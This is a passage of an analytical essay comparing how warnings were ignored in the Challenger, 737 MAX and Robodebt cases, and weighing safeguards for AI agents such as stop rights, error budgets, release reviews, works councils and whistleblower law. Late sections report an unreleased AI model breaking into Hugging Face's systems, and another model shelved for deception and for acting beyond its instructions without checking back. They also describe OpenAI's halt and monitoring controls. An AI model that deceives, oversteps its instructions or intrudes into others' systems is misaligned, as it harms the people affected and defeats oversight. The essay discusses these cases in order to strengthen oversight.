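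| 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| 2016 | After a test flight, engineers asked about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Colleagues, including test pilots, discounted the concerns |

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training, and its chief project engineer called this a "design objective". Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on Southwest's planes alone.

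This goal also affected how Boeing described MCAS. In the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, staff warned that emphasising it as a "new function" might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it as an addition to an existing system instead.

Some of the people who knew about these problems were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS, but Boeing ran it two years before the first crash, so the crashes cannot have influenced the answers.

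The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He later told the committee that he had not known at the time that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. This differs from a case in which a manager hears a warning and rejects it, because Teal did not know the design's main weaknesses when he approved it.

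Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share the internal documents containing the simulator result. The committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to disclose the test data, but considers withholding it inexcusable. It also argues that two crashes of a compliant aircraft show that the regulations are flawed. When the report came out, Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had been strengthening its safety culture.

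The Boeing records show more explicit trade-offs between money and safety features than the Challenger records, but they do not show that anyone at Boeing expected the aircraft to crash. When an engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", although he or she described in the same message how a pilot could gradually lose the fight against the system.

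### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019. Its main method was income averaging, which divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, equally between the year's 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

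Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While she is out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 over 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. Averaging her annual income of $26,000 makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been $50 a fortnight, or $650 in total, so the scheme would calculate that she owed $5,850, even though she owes nothing.

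Averaging gives roughly the right answer for someone with steady earnings, so mostly people with irregular work received false debts. They then had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010–11. Like Thiokol's engineers, they bore a burden of proof that would normally have fallen on the other side.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that in November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme.

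In February 2015 a briefing for the social services minister, Scott Morrison, still said that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said no change was needed. The commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had so allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects that finding.

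Staff handling the debts could see that many were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised this with her managers and, in early 2017, with the head of the Department of Human Services. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer in the department, told the inquiry that he had also raised concerns that year. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that senior public servants said they had questioned the scheme's legality, but that no action followed.

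Tribunals that heard individual appeals also rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision helped the person who appealed, but the government kept using averaging on everyone else. The scheme ended only after a 2019 Federal Court challenge. The next year, the government settled a class action and zeroed all debts that relied on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts.

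Parts of the Robodebt case fit the explanation that Vaughan rejected for Challenger. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also says public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. By 2023 a different party was in power, and it accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It had less to lose by doing so than the government that had run the scheme.

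### Where the warnings stopped

| | Challenger | 737 MAX | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Thiokol's engineers and managers, and some NASA managers | Some engineers, test pilots and authorised representatives | Government lawyers, and later frontline staff and tribunals |
| Who had authority | NASA's senior launch officials | Boeing's programme managers and the FAA | Ministers and heads of departments |
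| Cost of heeding the warning | A delay of hours, or of months if 53°F became a rule | A redesign, and discounts if it led to simulator training | A new law, or the loss of promised savings |
| How the wording changed | Advice not to launch became a concern that had been resolved | A new function became an addition to an existing system | A plan that needed a new law became one that did not |
| What forced a change | The loss of the shuttle and its crew | A second crash, after which regulators grounded the aircraft | A court case |

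In all three cases, the wording became less alarming before it reached the people with the most authority. This can happen without anyone lying. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way large organisations hide information through specialisation, distance and summaries. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials had to rely on brief reports from the teams responsible for them. "Thiokol had a concern and resolved it" was an accurate summary of the outcome, but it left out that the engineers still disagreed. The change in the Robodebt proposal is harder to excuse, because it reversed a statement about the law.

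Heeding a warning early would usually have been cheaper, but this is clearer in hindsight. Boeing could estimate what simulator training would cost it with Southwest, while the losses from a crash were large but uncertain. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the grounding eventually cost Boeing billions of dollars. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly, which addressed the two weaknesses its engineers had asked about.

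Internal dissent did not persuade any of these organisations to change course. The 737 MAX stayed in service after its first fatal crash. The FAA grounded it three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Inquiries are especially prone to it because they start with a disaster and work backwards to find the warnings. They seldom look for similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

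It is hard to say how unreasonable it was to overrule any particular objection to a shuttle launch, because the inquiries do not report how many serious objections managers overruled or how many proved correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers had made ten serious objections before each of the first 25 launches, and managers had overruled them all. The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th launch, so managers would have overruled 250 warnings, of which perhaps one correctly predicted a disaster. An inquiry could truthfully say that they had ignored a clear warning, but a manager who stopped for every warning would never have launched a shuttle.

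The case for delaying Challenger also looked weaker at the time than it does now. Someone on the call pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. Boisjoly said the leak on a colder flight had been much worse, but admitted he could not put a number on the danger. Vaughan adds that the engineers' hurried charts contained errors that undermined their argument. After the disaster, two investigators compared temperature and damage across all the launches, and the connection was obvious. Thiokol and NASA had the data before the launch, but nobody had made that comparison.

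Boeing's own test had shown that a pilot might take too long to respond to an MCAS failure, though its belief that pilots could handle one was not absurd. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and the crew landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them which switches would stop it. Other crews could not count on having that help.

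Memories can also change after a disaster. In his testimony, Boisjoly said managers had made a tough decision and had the right to overrule him. In a later essay quoted by GlobalSpec, he called their private discussion unethical and blamed "intense customer intimidation". Both statements may be sincere, but such changes are one reason Vaughan prefers records made at the time to later interviews.

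Hindsight is less of a problem when a warning states a fact rather than a prediction. Averaging was unlawful in 2014 whether or not anyone challenged it, and a competent lawyer could have established this immediately. An engineer could likewise have checked how many sensors MCAS used before any crash. But the warning that an O-ring would fail in the cold was a prediction, and honest experts could disagree about it.

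### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Engineers' warnings about AI agents include facts and predictions. In the invented shop, it is a fact that the agent's account can switch off fraud checks, and a prediction that the agent will do so. A manager who rejects the prediction may turn out to be right, but has no good reason not to check what the account can do.

These three cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often firms ignore sound warnings about agents. The technology was also different. MCAS and income averaging followed fixed rules, so engineers or lawyers could work out in advance what a given input would produce. An agent chooses its own steps, which makes many of its failures harder to predict and makes it easier for a manager to dismiss a warning as speculation.

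Most failures of AI agents also do much less harm than a plane crash and happen more often, so firms have more chances to learn from them. But damaged O-rings came to seem normal because small failures had no serious consequences. The engineers who have grown less careful about agents' permission requests could be at an early stage of normalisation, or responding sensibly to requests that were harmless.

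Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new design, and a fatal crash leads to a public investigation. A firm can usually give an AI agent access to its own systems without outside approval. It can also investigate any resulting outage privately, so the public may never find out if someone had warned the firm.

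## Which arrangements make it harder to ignore engineers' warnings?

At Thiokol, Boeing and the Australian government, warnings changed nothing unless somebody senior accepted them. Some arrangements set in advance what a warning will trigger, who has to answer it, or how a firm may treat the person who gives it. Most of these come from factories, hospitals and older software, so the evidence that they would work for AI agents is largely indirect.

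### The right to stop work

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the fault by the time the car leaves that part of the line. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a team member pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. The cord is mainly a way to get help quickly. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who were defeated by the burden of proof, a worker doesn't have to show that a fault is serious before someone looks at it.

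Toyota's cord came with other practices, such as job security at NUMMI, so the car plants' results can't be used to isolate its effect. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) provides a closer test in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors had to follow five hygiene steps when inserting a catheter into a large vein, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

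The Michigan study had no control group, and the right to stop a doctor was only one of several changes. When England tried a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined. Still, the Michigan rule gave junior staff authority over senior staff on a point that anyone in the room could check. An engineer who finds that an agent's account can switch off fraud checks also has something others can check, unlike an engineer who only has a bad feeling about a new model.

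A stop button for an agent gives engineers this authority only if the firm says who may press it without asking permission. In the invented shop, anyone on call could suspend the agent's right to change settings, and a second person would have to agree before the agent could make changes again. A day's pause would add about two hours of work, because engineers would go back to making the changes by hand. It would add much more work if the shop had already laid off the people who knew how to make them.

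OpenAI has built something similar for the models it is developing. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the most capable models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Few firms will want to pay for that much protection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing during development.

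The right to stop work fails when people are afraid to use it. A manager who angrily asks who stopped the agent can create that fear, even if the policy still allows stops. Firms can look for this problem by counting stops. If a busy team has not paused its agent once in six months, it is more likely that people are afraid to stop it than that they never had a reason to.

### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes what engineers at Google call an error budget, the amount of downtime that a service's availability target allows. A service with a 99.9 per cent target, for example, may be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Developers can keep releasing changes while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

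Managers and engineers still have to argue about the target, but they can do so before anyone has promised a launch. Once the target is set, an engineer does not need to persuade the technology chief that the service has become too fragile, because both can see the number. A firm could apply the same rule to an agent by requiring human approval for all its changes once the budget is used up.

The budget also gives managers who want to keep releasing features a selfish reason to support safeguards such as the staged rollout. In the invented shop, the 40-minute payment failure would use 93 per cent of the month's allowance. With the staged rollout, the same mistake would affect one payment in twenty, so it would count as two minutes and use about 5 per cent.

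The way a firm counts an outage affects how much of its failure allowance the outage uses. If Amazon measured its 13-hour outage against a 99.9 per cent target for the affected region alone, the outage would use about 18 months' allowance. If Amazon averaged it equally over its 39 regions, it would count as 20 minutes, less than half of one month's allowance. There is no sign that Amazon uses either method. A manager could also choose a target of 99 per cent, which allows more than seven hours of failure a month, or label an outage "planned maintenance".

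Firms can also get around the rule by granting exceptions. In the sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), disputes about the error budget go to the chief technology officer. In many firms, that officer has promised the board faster delivery. A firm could ask its chief technology officer to record each exception in writing and report the number to the board, so that the board could at least see how often the budget is overruled.

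An error budget measures failures that have already happened, so it does not reflect warnings about something that never has. If it tracks only availability, it also misses other kinds of failure. An agent that switches off fraud checks might leave the shop's availability at 100 per cent while thieves steal from it. The shop would need a separate measure for wrong payments, and should block the agent from the fraud checks. Most of the evidence for error budgets comes from engineers who use them, and who naturally tend to think they work, rather than from comparisons between similar teams with and without them.

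### Release reviews at AI developers

Companies that build AI models have formal checks that a model can fail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight as common features of these companies' policies.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Few companies have publicly cancelled a flagship product because of how it behaved in internal tests.

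The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The public does not know whether they asked OpenAI to cancel the release, or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. If everyone agreed to cancel, the case shows that OpenAI's managers will act on bad test results, but not that its researchers could have stopped a launch that managers wanted.

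OpenAI's written rules suggest that its safety reviewers could not block a release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

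The framework also lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is one of its more modest provisions, but it may be more useful to staff. At NASA, an unresolved disagreement became "a concern that had been resolved" as it was passed up the hierarchy, and the engineers had no chance to correct the account. Staff who can read the recommendation can at least check whether it still reflects what they meant.

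The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the provision gives a manager worried about competitors a legitimate way to reopen decisions about safeguards. These terms may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

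EconoTimes, citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that by November the company required a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, but disagreements about disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders appoint.

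Reviews can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which existing tests had not caught. In response, OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. An ordinary firm can run a similar trial with little effort by letting a few engineers use an agent on unimportant systems and asking them what went wrong before anyone approves it for production.

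OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. It was also under unusual pressure to be careful, because in July another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without that pressure. Outsiders may be able to judge the next decision better, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company, under rules that cover disputes and discussions with employees.

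### Works councils and union contracts

German employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which German courts have long interpreted to include any technology capable of doing so. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair makes a binding decision.

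This gives German engineers considerable power over usage targets. A firm that wants to count each engineer's tokens, or use an agent's logs in performance ratings, will normally have to negotiate with the council first. The council has less power over an agent's permissions. The employer must tell the council about plans to use AI and consult it early enough for its suggestions to matter, but can then reject them. The council can bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense, which helps members who have never worked with agents.

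The rules can give a firm that wants to avoid negotiations a reason to prefer tools it cannot log, even though official guidance recommends logging what agents do. In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts and so was not monitoring them. Many employees have no works council at all. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have one, although large workplaces usually do.

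Union contracts can go further than the law. The Hollywood writers' 2023 contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers struck for almost five months to win this and other terms. Software engineers rarely have a union that could organise such a strike, and the game testers at ZeniMax won only notice and a right to bargain.

Economists have mostly studied whether worker representation discourages investment, because owners might hesitate to buy machines if workers can later demand a larger share of the profits. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, tested this using a German reform of August 1994. Stock corporations founded before the reform had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while smaller ones founded afterwards did not. The paper compared firms founded shortly before and after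 the reform and found no effect on wages. Investment was, if anything, higher in firms with worker representatives.

The evidence about works councils is weaker. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a council had somewhat less digital technology than similar workplaces without one, though councils seemed to encourage it where much of the work was physically demanding. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini (2023) studied more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Both results are correlations, but together they suggest that representatives care more about how a technology affects the work than about opposing technology in general.

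None of these studies measured whether managers listened to warnings. The best evidence on that comes from mining. *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (Morantz, 2013) found that unionised American coal mines had substantially fewer serious injuries and deaths than comparable non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. Unions might bargain less hard over faulty agents, however, because most of the victims would be customers rather than union members.

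### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid firms to punish people who give warnings, and some also require a channel for reports, but they do not make managers accept the warnings. The table shows how four of these laws would apply to the engineer in the hypothetical shop, who wants the agent's account to have fewer permissions.

| Law | Status | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, because the shop does not develop frontier models |
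| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Yes, if she works there and reasonably believes the shop is breaking a law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Yes, if she works in the EU and reports a breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws, such as data protection |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill introduced in May 2025 | Possibly, if the agent seriously endangers the public |

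SB 53 applies only to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that deletes a customer database would rarely cause that much harm.

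The federal bill would cover more people. As introduced, it protects employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It covers the use of AI as well as its development. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

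Nearly all these laws are hard for an engineer to use because a reckless decision can be legal. Giving an agent too much access to customers' personal data may breach data-protection law, but letting it change how long the software waits for a bank's reply probably breaks no law. She would do better to report the first problem, in writing, even if the second worries her more. In the United States, federal labour law may also protect her if she is not a supervisor and joins colleagues in objecting to a usage target, because it covers joint action over working conditions.

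The AI Act instead places duties on firms that use "high-risk" systems. They must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep each system's logs for at least six months, and suspend any system they have reason to think is dangerous. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. High-risk uses include evaluating employees' performance and deciding on promotions, but most coding agents and the shop's settings agent would fall outside the list. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for AI that evaluates employees.

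Some evidence suggests that reporting channels help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed reports from more than a thousand American public companies. Companies whose staff made more use of internal channels later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may attract more reports, but the result contradicts the common fear that many reports are a sign of a bad company.

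*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), examines alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. A law may let whistleblowers win compensation for retaliation years later, but that does little to reassure an employee who is deciding whether to speak up now.

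### Would a veto slow useful tools?

Someone with the power to block an agent will be criticized for approving one that fails, but probably not for blocking one that would have worked, so she has a reason to block too many. This objection will persuade managers who have seen a security team delay a harmless tool for three months, and the German finding that workplaces with councils had less digital technology gives it some support.

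Much of the damage depends on how long an objection lasts. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, the engineer who feared for her job objected to 54, of which 45 were harmless. If each objection were a permanent veto, the firm would lose half of its 90 harmless deployments. If each objection instead paused a deployment for two working days while someone else checked it, the firm would lose 90 working days across the 45 harmless projects, and nine of the ten dangerous deployments would be checked.

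A pause can become a formality if the manager just waits two days. To prevent this, the firm could require a named manager to answer the objection in writing before the deployment continues.

The objection still holds for small, reversible changes, which are rarely worth a review. Managers and engineers will disagree about which changes are small, but they can settle that once by agreeing on a list, as the hypothetical shop did.

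### Ranking the arrangements by evidence

The evidence is strongest for the right to stop work, though far from conclusive. Workers at Toyota used it many times a day and got an answer each time, and the Michigan hospitals improved a great deal after adopting a version of it. The evidence for worker representation is almost as strong. The research on it is more rigorous, but most of it shows that representation does little harm to investment, and only the mining study directly concerns safety.

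Legal protection and reporting channels rank third because the large study of internal reports is encouraging, but the experience of named whistleblowers is not. Release reviews come fourth. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a striking example, but it is a single case, and most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI. Error budgets have the weakest evidence but are the easiest to test. A firm with twenty teams could give error budgets to ten of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' outages and releases a year later.
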